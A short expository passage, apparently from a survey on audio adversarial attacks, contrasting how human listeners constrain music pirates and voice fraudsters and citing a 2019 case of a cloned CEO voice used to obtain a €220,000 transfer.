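Human listeners limit attackers differently in music piracy and voice fraud. A music pirate can accept some noise as long as people still enjoy the song. In voice fraud, the attacker may have to convince only a person and not a speaker verification system, as in a 2019 case that Kamel and colleagues describe. Criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and persuaded an executive at a British energy company to transfer €220,000.
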